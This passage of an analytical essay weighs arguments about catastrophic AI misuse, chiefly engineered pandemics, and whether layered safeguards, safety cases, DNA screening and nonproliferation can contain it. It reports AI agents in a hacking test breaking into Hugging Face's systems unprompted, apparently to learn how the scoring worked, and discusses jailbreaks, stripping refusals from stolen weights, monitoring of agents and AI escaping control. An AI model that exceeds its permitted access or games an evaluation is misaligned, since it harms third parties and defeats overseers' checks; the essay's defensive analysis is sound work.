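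The objection Amodei calls the best is that an attack may be possible without anyone choosing to carry it out. Disturbed people are unpredictable, and he admits that biological weapons may not appeal to them. A germ may well infect the attacker, can't easily single out the people he hates, and doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. The work would also take months, even with an AI system explaining each stage, and most disturbed people may lack the patience.

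Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". Motives change for no visible reason, and ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. He says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible. But he thinks the risk of a major attack is serious over several years and millions of people, since the motive has to occur only once.

That last reply, "it only has to happen once", is a good argument about contagious disease but a poor one about exploding robots. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. If the result is a single small nuclear device, most cities survive. If it is a disease that can kill billions from one release, he thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years.

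Amodei also notes that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common later, though no change in technology explains the shift. Murderers seem to copy each other. If so, the availability of a new weapon may tempt very few of them, which supports the objection, but one successful attack could lead others to imitate it. Bostrom expects the same in his hypothetical case of easily made nuclear bombs, because everybody would have the idea in mind after the first explosion.

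On balance, the objection gives a good reason to expect fewer and later attacks than the calculation with three million people suggests, but not to expect none. It would weaken if AI agents took over more of the tedious work, because attackers would then need less patience.

Amodei says we should probably worry substantially more about people who use AI to seize power than about those who use it to destroy. He explains that seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, so the main threat comes from the strongest actors, whereas anyone may manage to destroy something that is hard to defend.

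The second *International AI Safety Report*, published by Bengio and colleagues in February 2026, divides the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The chapters on malicious use cover criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, but none covers seizures of power. The report's main contribution is its authority, since more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it, although those experts do not endorse any particular policy. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected.

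### Whether misalignment comes first

Amodei's argument assumes that the geniuses will do what a malicious person tells them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, disagree. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them part by part, so nobody can choose the aims a system ends up with. They say a superhuman system produced by anything like today's methods would pursue strange aims of its own and humanity would not survive, whether a terrorist, a dictator or a well-meaning company had built it. If they are right, arguing over who should control superhuman AI is futile, because nobody could control it.

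An incident in July 2026 gives this view some support. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Nobody had told the agents to attack the company, and METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

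So serious harm does not require a malicious order. But the incident also adds to the concern about misuse, because these agents could hack, which ChaosGPT could not do in 2023. A malicious person with agents like these would at least try to use them for something worse than attacking a scoring system.

Most people who fear misuse would answer Yudkowsky and Soares by pointing to weaker systems. To help somebody make a virus, a model only has to be knowledgeable and keep answering questions for a few months. It doesn't have to be superhuman or reliably loyal. If such models are possible, they will probably arrive before superhuman ones, and an argument about superhuman systems doesn't cover the time in between.

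Amodei also denies that misalignment is inevitable. He thinks the pessimists mistake a tidy conceptual argument for proof and wrongly assume that a model must single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal. He says Anthropic's researchers find that models are psychologically much messier, with a range of humanlike characters learned from human writing. He still takes misalignment seriously, because strange behaviour in a very capable system could be disastrous even if it doesn't tend to seek power. Readers may want to discount his confidence a little, since his company sells these systems.

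Some attackers don't need to control the AI they use. A would-be dictator does, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung pointed out, but someone who wants everyone dead could release a dangerous system and let it act freely. Hendrycks and colleagues add people who would do this without malice, because they believe that machines ought to succeed humanity, and quote Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, as saying that "we should not resist succession". In such cases the same event would be both misuse and misalignment. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly respond that the attacker then adds very little to the danger, because some careless company would have released a similar system soon afterwards.

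The dispute is therefore partly about timing. If superhuman systems are close and nobody can control them, misuse is a minor concern by comparison. If they are some years off, or developers learn to control them, people will be able to direct very capable machines for a long time, and it will matter a great deal who those people are.

### The obstacles that stories skip

Other doubters ask how anyone, human or machine, would physically kill so many people. RAND researchers examined the most extreme case, human extinction, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They found it would be immensely difficult to cause through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate, because people are so numerous, widely scattered and adaptable. A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's population would still leave about 800,000 people alive. But the researchers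 could not rule out extinction.

Extinction is much harder to cause than catastrophe, though. A disease that killed one person in a hundred would kill about 80 million people without putting humanity in danger of dying out. RAND's conclusion is therefore evidence against the more extreme claims about misuse, but it hardly affects the rest. It may even make malice more important relative to accident. If extinction would take a sustained effort to get past many obstacles, somebody or something would have to want it, and that could be a human.

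RAND's method is more useful to the doubters than its conclusion, because the same practical questions apply to stories about mass death. For the start-up story, they can ask how the group would get its materials, who would do the laboratory work, and what would happen when that work goes wrong.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, an organised group that wanted to bring about the end of the world, faced these problems. Amodei writes that Seiichi Endo, one of its leading figures, had trained in virology at Kyoto University and tried to produce both anthrax and Ebola, but failed. The cult turned to the nerve agent sarin. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed at least 13 people and injured thousands more, far short of what the cult wanted.

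Amodei replies that the bar is substantially lower now than it was in 1995, and that AI could lower it further. That is plausible, since Aum lacked expertise, which a good model can offer. But he says Aum also lacked resources, and a group with better advice would still have to buy equipment and hide its laboratory from the neighbours. If it needed several attempts, it would risk being noticed each time.

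## The case that security engineering makes such a catastrophe unlikely

A group like Aum Shinrikyo that used a hosted AI model would still face most of the practical obstacles the cult faced, and it would also have to get past a company that wants to keep it out. People who think catastrophic misuse is unlikely mostly argue that an attacker must overcome all of these obstacles and that very few people could. They don't claim that any one obstacle is very strong.

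People who work on the problem usually make this case conditionally. Amodei says "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. RAND's security researchers and developers' safety policies take a similar position, that good engineering could make a catastrophe unlikely if somebody pays for it and maintains it.

### Few doors to guard

Frontier AI is easier to guard than common tools such as kitchen knives because so few companies can build it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at RAND, the security firm Irregular and elsewhere, points out that AI development is concentrated in a small number of private laboratories. Dangerous new abilities therefore tend to appear first on a few companies' computers, and those companies decide who may use them. The companies can also agree on common rules. Zvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled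 As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary on AI news, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

The head start is temporary, because other developers catch up and some publish their weights. But defenders can use that time to fix the software a new model could break into, or to get DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

Gekker and colleagues are less reassuring about who might attack these few entry points. They say that no single company can handle hostile states, and the experts they consulted ranked a national strategy to deter such states as the top priority. Gekker and colleagues disclose that some of them work for Irregular, which sells the kind of services they recommend. Even so, a security firm has little reason to exaggerate how much a company can do without the government.

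### What an attacker would have to get past

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the layers of protection that an imaginary developer puts around a hosted model. Someone who wants help with a weapon has to open an account under a verified identity. A classifier, a program trained to recognise dangerous content, checks each request and blocks it if it looks harmful. If the request gets through, the model should refuse, because the developer has trained it to. If the model answers anyway, another classifier checks the question and the answer together.

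The classifiers log whatever they block. After repeated suspicious requests, the developer suspends the account, then warns the user, and finally bans them. Staff review the worst cases and report them to the authorities. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on the black market if a novice could afford them, and updates the model and its filters every 24 hours using what it finds.

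The log lets the developer limit how often an attacker can try. Suppose a trick gets past the filters one time in twenty. An attacker who can try it twenty times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. If the developer closes the attacker's account after three tries, that chance is 14%, and the attacker needs a new identity to continue.

Developers use parts of this scheme in practice. Amodei accepts that all models can be jailbroken, and says Anthropic therefore added classifiers for biological weapons in mid-2025 as a second line of defence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the same approach, with layers meant to alert staff as well as block harm.

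### Stricter rules for stronger models

Developers can also tighten security as models improve. Most leading developers have a frontier safety policy, which links the precautions the company must take to what its models can do. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea in 2023 and the first such policy began as a pilot that September.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing the model. It reaches "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented routes, which requires safeguards during development as well. On 1 September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown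 flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then paused part of its training for two weeks and begun monitoring all of Astra's work with tools. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

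This is fair evidence that a developer can tighten its rules quickly and at some expense. But those measures monitor OpenAI's own agents for misbehaviour, not its customers. They also followed the break-in at Hugging Face, and tightening a policy after an incident works only if the first incident is survivable. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its framework because the old one was out of date.

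OpenAI has since suggested that every developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models cross an agreed capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the requirement.

### Multiplying the layers

If an attacker has to pass every layer, the expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of passing each one:

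successes per year = attempts per year × chance of passing layer 1 × chance of passing layer 2 × …

Suppose 100 people a year try to cause a catastrophe with a hosted model (all the numbers here are invented). One in 20 gets past the safeguards, one in 5 of those gets past the checks on users, and one in 100 of those manages the physical steps, such as obtaining materials and making them work. That gives 100 × 1/20 × 1/5 × 1/100, or 0.01 successes a year. At a steady yearly rate *r*, the chance of at least one success in ten years is 1 − e^(−10*r*), or about 10% here.

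Without the first two layers, the same 100 people would succeed once a year on average, and a catastrophe within the decade would be almost certain. So two imperfect layers, one of which lets through a fifth of the people who test it, have cut the expected rate of successful attacks a hundredfold. A further layer that stopped nine attackers in ten would reduce the chance of a catastrophe within ten years to about 1%.

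The most attractive feature of this argument is that it doesn't require perfect security. But a catastrophe can be unlikely and still be too great a risk. A one-in-ten chance of mass death within a decade is far better than near-certainty, but few people would accept that level of risk to board an aircraft.

### When the multiplication fails

The calculation treats all 100 attackers as equally able. Suppose instead that two of them can pass each layer half the time. Each then has a 1/8 chance of getting through all three layers, so together they average 0.25 successes a year. Over ten years, those two alone have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and the other 98 add little to that risk.

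These two are only 2% of the people who start, but they make up about a third of those who reach the physical steps, because the earlier layers have removed most of the others. The correct figure for each layer is therefore the chance of passing it *among people who have passed the earlier layers*. Multiplying the pass rates each layer would have among everyone who starts is correct only if the layers fail independently.

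A developer could easily miss this. If it tested each layer separately on all 100 attackers, it would find average passing rates of about 6%, 21% and 2%. Multiplying these rates would give an estimate of 0.024 successes a year, less than a tenth of the true rate, even though each test was accurate.

Defenders reasonably reply that the example assumes the same two people have every skill. Someone who is good at fooling a chatbot may be bad at laboratory work. If the skills were instead spread across six people, two for each layer, the total would be only about 0.02 a year. This separation of skills helps against lone attackers, but an organised group could recruit someone with each skill.

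Layers can also fail together for reasons unrelated to skill. Someone who steals the weights avoids both the safeguards and the checks on users. An attacker who gets past the safeguards can ask the model for help with the physical steps, so the one-in-100 figure may be too low for such attackers, depending on how useful the model's help is in practice.

None of this refutes the layered argument, but it does mean that a defender should test the layers together against the best attackers likely to appear, and should prefer layers that fail for different reasons. For example, a DNA supplier's check on an order doesn't depend on the AI developer's software, so a jailbreak that defeats the developer's safeguards won't defeat the supplier's check.

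### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear weapons provide the best evidence that layered security can contain something catastrophic. Since 1945 several states have built tens of thousands of warheads and entrusted them to many soldiers, some of whom must have been angry, drunk, indebted or mentally ill. No one is known to have detonated a warhead without authorization.

The United States relies on three measures in particular to prevent unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Permissive action links are locks inside a weapon that prevent anyone from arming it without the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because officials feared that allied troops, or a rogue officer, might use one. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. The two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a weapon. Personnel reliability programmes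 check the health, conduct and finances of people who work with the weapons, and supervisors remove those who give cause for concern.

Each of these measures guards against failures in the others. A soldier who deceives the doctors still has a colleague beside him, and if the two conspire, they still lack the code. The personnel programmes have had embarrassing failures, but none led to a detonation.

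It is harder to say how much credit the locks deserve. Nobody set off a weapon without authority before 1962 either, although arsenals were much smaller for most of that time. Britain's air-dropped bombs still had no coded locks when it retired the last of them in 1998. Perhaps very few people with access to a warhead have ever wanted to use it without authority. Luck may also explain the record. If the yearly chance of an unauthorised detonation had been 3%, there would still have been a one-in-twelve chance of seeing none from 1945 to 2026. The record is strong evidence that such a disaster was not bound to happen soon, but weaker evidence that the risk was tiny.

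The comparison with AI fails most badly over copying. Someone who steals a warhead has only one, its owner can see that it is gone, and its lock is still inside it. Someone who steals a model's weights can make more copies, and the owner may not notice the theft because the originals are still there. The thief can also train away the model's refusals, which are the nearest thing it has to a built-in lock.

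Engineers may be able to narrow this gap. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights among their top ten priorities. A thief who took the module would have trouble extracting the weights. The top ten also included confidential computing, which uses protected areas of a chip to shield the weights even while the model is running. Neither measure would help with a copy that had already been stolen or leaked.

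AI developers also face commercial pressures that states guarding nuclear weapons do not. They make money by answering requests from millions of strangers, and they can lose business to rivals that spend less on security. Amodei says classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and he worries that companies will remove theirs to save money, since no law requires them. The nuclear record therefore shows what layered security can achieve when its owner accepts almost any expense and inconvenience, which AI companies have not yet done.

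### Safety cases

Regulators in some dangerous industries ask operators for a safety case, not just a list of precautions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The operator has to state its claims, the evidence for each, and how the claims together support the conclusion, so a critic can challenge a particular step.

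Shah and colleagues distinguish two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help with a catastrophe, and supports this with tests on similar but harmless tasks. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model is capable enough but argues that its safeguards will stop people from using it that way. An inability case is easier to make, but developers lose that option as models improve. OpenAI, for example, could hardly make an inability case about Astra's hacking ability.

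On 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" but says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

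According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a "dissent report", which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't respond to a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

These rules are sensible and would also suit a case about misuse, but they don't amount to one. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover training, not deployment, and are meant to stop misaligned agents. Zvi thought they would put the industry "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them, but was unsure that they would be enough. In Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, David Robinson,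 who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, complains that AI companies lack the layers of redundancy that nuclear power plants have.

### A worked safety case for misuse

Clymer and colleagues wrote their example to show what a control case for misuse would look like. Their imaginary developer has to show that its model does not add more than a set amount of expected harm per year. To do so, it has to establish roughly the following:

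- the model could cause harm on that scale only by helping novices along one known route;
- the developer's tests, if anything, underestimate the safeguards;
- the developer would notice rising danger and correct it within a month;
- the safeguards will stay in place.

The second claim requires the most work. The developer pays a red team to try to defeat the safeguards, and records how long the team takes to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The team must be more skilled than real novices, have at least the same resources, and earn large sums for succeeding. The requests must represent what an attacker would need, and the model must behave in the test as it would in use.

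The developer then converts the results into an estimate of risk:

risk per year = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from a success. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds. The developer calculates the risk the model adds by subtracting the risk if the model had never been released from the risk with the safeguarded model.

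In this formula, safeguards add to the time an attack takes. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an unguarded model would give a novice a one-in-ten chance after ten weeks' work, and that getting round the safeguards takes another fifteen. The novice then needs 25 weeks for the same chance. If half of all attackers would persist for ten weeks but only one in twenty would persist for 25, the safeguards stop nine-tenths of those who would otherwise have worked long enough to have that chance. This fits Amodei's point that most disturbed people may lack patience.

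A universal jailbreak would remove most of the delay at once. Clymer and colleagues simulated this by making the safeguards fail completely while attackers were at various stages of their work. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a developer that reacted within one month would be in time. The result depends on invented settings and the assumption that attacks take at least two weeks and often far longer. It also assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't prompt more people to try, which seems optimistic.

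Clymer and colleagues call their formula a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and they leave open what to do about attacks that need only a few requests or cause harm within days. The formula also assumes that each attempt is independent of the others.

The example also covers a narrow range of attackers. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, which excludes the two skilled attackers who dominated the earlier calculation, as well as a terrorist organisation with a trained virologist. As evidence that the safeguards will stay in place, the imaginary developer offers its own commitments and its judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them, but a state that stole the weights could remove them.

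## The case that security engineering will not be enough

Many critics would still expect trouble even if a real developer did everything that the imaginary one promises and its safeguards worked as well as it hoped. Three of their four arguments concern the developer's competitors, the passage of time and the downsides of caution, rather than flaws in the developer's own work. The fourth is about the safeguards themselves.

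### The least protected model

An attacker can pick which model to use. Suppose ten companies offer models good enough to help with some attack (the numbers are invented). Nine of them stop 99 attempts in 100, and the tenth stops only half. On average the ten stop about 94%, but an attacker who goes straight to the tenth company gets through half the time. Even if the other nine doubled their spending on safeguards, his chance of success would stay the same.

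Some capable models have no working safeguards. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), the security engineer Eric Rescorla points out that it is already easy to find versions of popular open-weight models that have been trained not to refuse requests. He calls safeguards on hosted models "modestly effective", but thinks it impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing AI.

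Switching to the least protected model helps attackers only if it is good enough for the job. Rescorla accepts that attackers who fall back on open-weight models have to find their own computing power and put up with slightly worse results. When only one company's model has a dangerous new ability, attackers have no alternative, so a careful company protects people from that ability until another model has it. Companies can also agree on a minimum standard, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to, which would help with a careless competitor but not with weights that are already public.

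### Buying time

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that the public can get AI abilities only a few months behind those of the strongest models. Treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons are at least somewhat enforceable, they say, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no such physical bottleneck in AI, where the core techniques are widely known. Nobody can take back a model once it has been released for download, so attackers can keep trying to break its safeguards for years after its developer judged them adequate.

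But a few months are worth having if defenders use them. Suppose a developer restricts a model that finds software flaws to vetted users for half a year. In that time, a browser company can find and fix the flaws in its browser and send users the update, but a water company whose pumps run on software from a firm that has since closed probably can't. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that a delay can help defenders prepare, and object mainly to treating it as a solution. Most supporters of access control could accept that objection, since they also describe the delay as temporary.

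*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) disputes the point about uranium. It argues that advanced AI chips can play the same part, because few companies can make them and a model's capability depends largely on the computing power that goes into it. This argument applies better to building models than to using them, since running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. Chip controls might therefore stop a terrorist group from building a frontier model, which it probably couldn't do anyway, but they would do less to stop it from running one that somebody else had released.

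### The cost of being careful

Amodei compares his worry that companies will drop their filters to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly although all would do better by cooperating. Suppose two rivals each spend 5% of their running costs on filters. A company that drops its filters can undercut a rival that keeps them, and it still saves money if the rival has already dropped them, so both end up without filters. The victims of an attack would mostly be strangers, so the companies would bear little of the harm themselves.

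Companies also have a reason not to look too hard for problems. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) compares two kinds of test. A company that checks whether its model will produce forbidden text can fix what it finds and avoid bad press. If it instead builds the best hacking system it can around the model, to learn what criminals might do, it may discover a danger it cannot remove, and would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a hacking tool. Because developers are better off not knowing the results of this second kind of test, Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to run it.

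These predictions have not held in every case. OpenAI looked for hacking ability in Astra, announced what it found and accepted the burden of extra monitoring. But this was soon after the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI's conduct is a weak guide to what a struggling competitor would do.

A law that made every company keep its filters would remove the dilemma, at least among companies subject to it. Amodei wants to begin with transparency rules, but thinks the time for legislation targeted at biological weapons may be near. Foreign developers are harder to regulate. Amodei is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI, but makes a partial exception for biology, since even dictatorships don't want terrorists to start a pandemic.

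### Requests that look innocent

Even if every company kept its safeguards, a model would often be unable to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email itself might just mention a deadline and ask the reader to open a document. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model never sees, so the model could be sure of refusing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

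They say the same of biology, where most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work. Trying to make a model that can't be misused, they write, is "like trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things". AI agents make the problem harder, because an attack can consist of many steps that are each harmless on their own. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that filters that judge one request or answer at a time will miss such attacks.

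Attackers are harder to stop because they are rare. Suppose one biology question in a million comes from a would-be attacker, and a filter catches 99% of such questions but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else's. Out of a million questions, it would flag about 10,000 innocent ones along with the attacker's. The developer could block them all and frustrate legitimate users, or let most of them through and probably miss the attacker.

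A developer can do better by looking at whole accounts, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede. An account may contain hundreds of questions, which together give an analyst much more evidence than any one of them. A working virologist's account would still look alarming, but the developer can ask her who she is and where she works. Trusted access is based on this reasoning, and it supplies some of the context that a single request lacks.

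Some requests are also recognizably harmful without further context. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a 2024 reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others elsewhere, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also think it can be worth refusing all requests for nude images, because a model can't tell whether the person shown has consented.

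The same trade-off applies to weapons, and it depends on how many innocent people need the same help and how much harm a malicious person could do with it. Nearly everyone writes emails, and a phishing email does limited damage. But very few people need help making a virus spread more easily, and one misuse could kill millions, so a developer can reasonably refuse everyone it hasn't vetted. The argument from context is therefore strong for fraud and much of hacking, and weakest for the most dangerous parts of biology. It still has some force there, because an attacker can ask about the ordinary laboratory steps without mentioning their purpose.

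### Defending further downstream

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be "downstream" of the model, where attackers use its output. They point out that email filters, browser warnings and staff training already stop many phishing attacks, whether a person or an AI wrote the message. They call the broader aim resilience, meaning a society's capacity to deal with harm. Rescorla likewise wants to stop would-be weapon-makers in the physical world, by restricting materials and watching for people who try to get them.

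Downstream defences work even when attackers use open-weight models, stolen models or no AI at all, but several of the most important ones are far from finished.

Laboratories commonly buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and one defence against misuse is for these companies to screen the orders. They compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. In an MIT test that Amodei cites, 36 of 38 companies supplied sequences from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. Turning such sequences into a working virus takes skill, but the result is still dismal for a defence that so many people rely on.

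In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. A presidential order of May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. These rules were aimed at publicly funded buyers, and a terrorist is unlikely to be one. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that no federal law required DNA synthesis companies to screen orders.

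Voluntary screening of DNA orders has the same weakness as voluntary AI safeguards, because a customer can look for the least careful supplier. Rescorla adds that AI might help people design biological agents that screening doesn't recognise. Still, a DNA company has to post a physical object to an address, which gives the police more leads than a downloaded file does.

If an attacker gets past these checks, the next defence is to notice the outbreak early. Health agencies already test sewage for known viruses such as polio. An engineered virus might not be on their lists, so some researchers propose reading all the genetic material in a sample and looking for anything spreading unusually fast. Early warning is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, they double seven times in four weeks, so a warning four weeks earlier comes when 1/128 as many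 people are infected.

Amodei supports work on early detection, air purification, protective equipment and faster vaccines, but expects only limited help from them for now, because even after an outbreak is detected, a government has to organise tests, vaccines and treatment for millions of people while the disease spreads. He therefore sees DNA screening and similar measures as additions to safeguards on AI, not replacements for them.

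Software defenders have made more progress. Rescorla reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 security flaws in the Firefox browser for its maker, Mozilla. Some people at Mozilla expect defenders to eventually run out of flaws to find, because a program contains a finite number of them. Rescorla thinks this may be right in the long run. But Mozilla had early access to Mythos, and most defenders will be searching at the same time as attackers with similar tools. Once a fix exists, the people who run the software still have to install it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that operators of power and water systems may take years or decades to do so, because they can't interrupt the service or because the original supplier has gone out of business.

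AI might also let programmers replace vulnerable software. Rescorla describes how the developers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, used an Anthropic model to translate it into Rust in less than two weeks. Rust prevents some common kinds of flaw, but Rescorla isn't sure that such rewrites will be safer, since nobody can carefully review so much new code so quickly.

Zhuo and colleagues think defenders will have to build hacking agents. They argue that a shortage of skilled labour has so far protected small targets, which weren't worth the work of a sophisticated attack. An AI agent can attack thousands of targets cheaply and make a profit even if most attacks fail. They would keep the defenders' hacking agents inside closed, audited test networks and use the findings to train agents that can only defend. This seems sensible, but it creates another dangerous model that somebody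 might steal.

Kapoor and Narayanan are less worried about hacking. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders gained more from them than attackers, partly because defenders know their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan still expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and admit that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, which the US government does badly. Rescorla shares their preference for downstream defences, but thinks attackers now have the advantage in software and may keep it for some time.

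Downstream defences are most advanced in software and least advanced in biology, even though a biological attack is more likely to kill millions and so matters more to anyone mainly worried about catastrophe.

### Keeping dangerous models from spreading

Others conclude from these unfinished defences that the release of the most dangerous models should be delayed. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They would restrict AI that can engineer weapons of mass destruction. They call their three-part approach nonproliferation, after the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

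The first part is to keep track of advanced chips. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were where they should be. A chip could also estimate its location by timing signals from known places, and switch itself off if smuggled abroad. The second part is to protect model weights from terrorists and disaffected staff. Hendrycks and colleagues don't propose to secure the weights against a superpower, which they think would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They worry more about developers publishing the weights of a model that can help make biological weapons, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to release a plague. The last part is to use the kinds of safeguards developers already use.

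*Superintelligence Strategy* expects rival states to deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI by threatening sabotage, which could range from secret interference with a training run to an attack on a data centre. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Such threats might restrain a government, but they would do nothing about a lone poisoner, and a mistaken attack could start a war.

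Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) go further in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. They want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, which they hope would avert misuse as well as loss of control, war and concentration of power. One of their plans is to stop making advanced AI chips. Only a few dozen advanced factories make these chips, so rival states could check fairly easily that the others had stopped. That might delay more capable models, but it would do little to prevent misuse of existing models, which can run on chips already made.

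A 2025 paper compared five plans for restricting AI, including one by Hendrycks and colleagues. Every plan needs substantial control over computing power, and most need limits on the release of open weights. Most also depend on technology that is far from ready. For example, the paper rated chips that report their own location as "low" in readiness, which means that not even a working prototype exists. Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested, also in 2025, that a software update to existing chips could do much of this job, so at least one of the two papers was wrong about how much work remained.

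Hendrycks and colleagues also reject a voluntary halt, because armed forces want the abilities that are supposed to trigger a halt, and nobody could verify that a rival had stopped. Barnett and colleagues agree that verification is essential, and want governments to start building the means now. Some of those means are intrusive, such as tracking where leading researchers are and whom they work for, to make sure they haven't joined a secret project. Barnett and colleagues accept that their proposals would greatly expand governments' power over AI, but warn that controls would have to be even harsher if governments waited until dangerous models were in use.

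Narayanan and Kapoor think such controls are both oppressive and fragile. If a society relies on keeping models scarce, one leak or one cheaper training method could leave it unprotected. In their essay on government intervention, they describe how the United States once restricted the export of encryption software because it might help criminals. It later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The example is a fair warning about officials who see only the dangers of a new technology, but it doesn't show that every such restriction is a mistake, because encryption could never have started a pandemic.

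### Where the two camps part

Although their proposals differ, both camps accept that determined people can often get round a model's safeguards, that nobody can take back published weights, and that society should get better at stopping attacks whether or not AI is involved. Even the rule that Hendrycks and colleagues propose resembles the recommendation in *AI as Normal Technology* to judge each field by whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

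Resilience partly means learning from attacks. In the early years of the internet, worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and the software industry responded with better browsers, operating systems and ways of distributing fixes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to adapt to AI in a similar way. Like OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face break-in, this kind of adaptation works only if the first serious attacks are survivable, and the first engineered pandemic might kill tens of millions of people.

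They also disagree about which danger is worse. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, and worry that restrictions would concentrate control of powerful AI. Barnett and colleagues also fear concentrated power, but they think AI systems might escape human control altogether. A halt would protect against both misuse and misalignment, so they see more benefit in it than someone who worries only about misuse would.

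A government could give defenders wide access to models that find software flaws, but restrict models that can help make a pandemic virus to vetted laboratories. However, one general-purpose model may do both, and publishing its weights would release both abilities. How much that matters depends on how much the model helps someone who wants to make a weapon.

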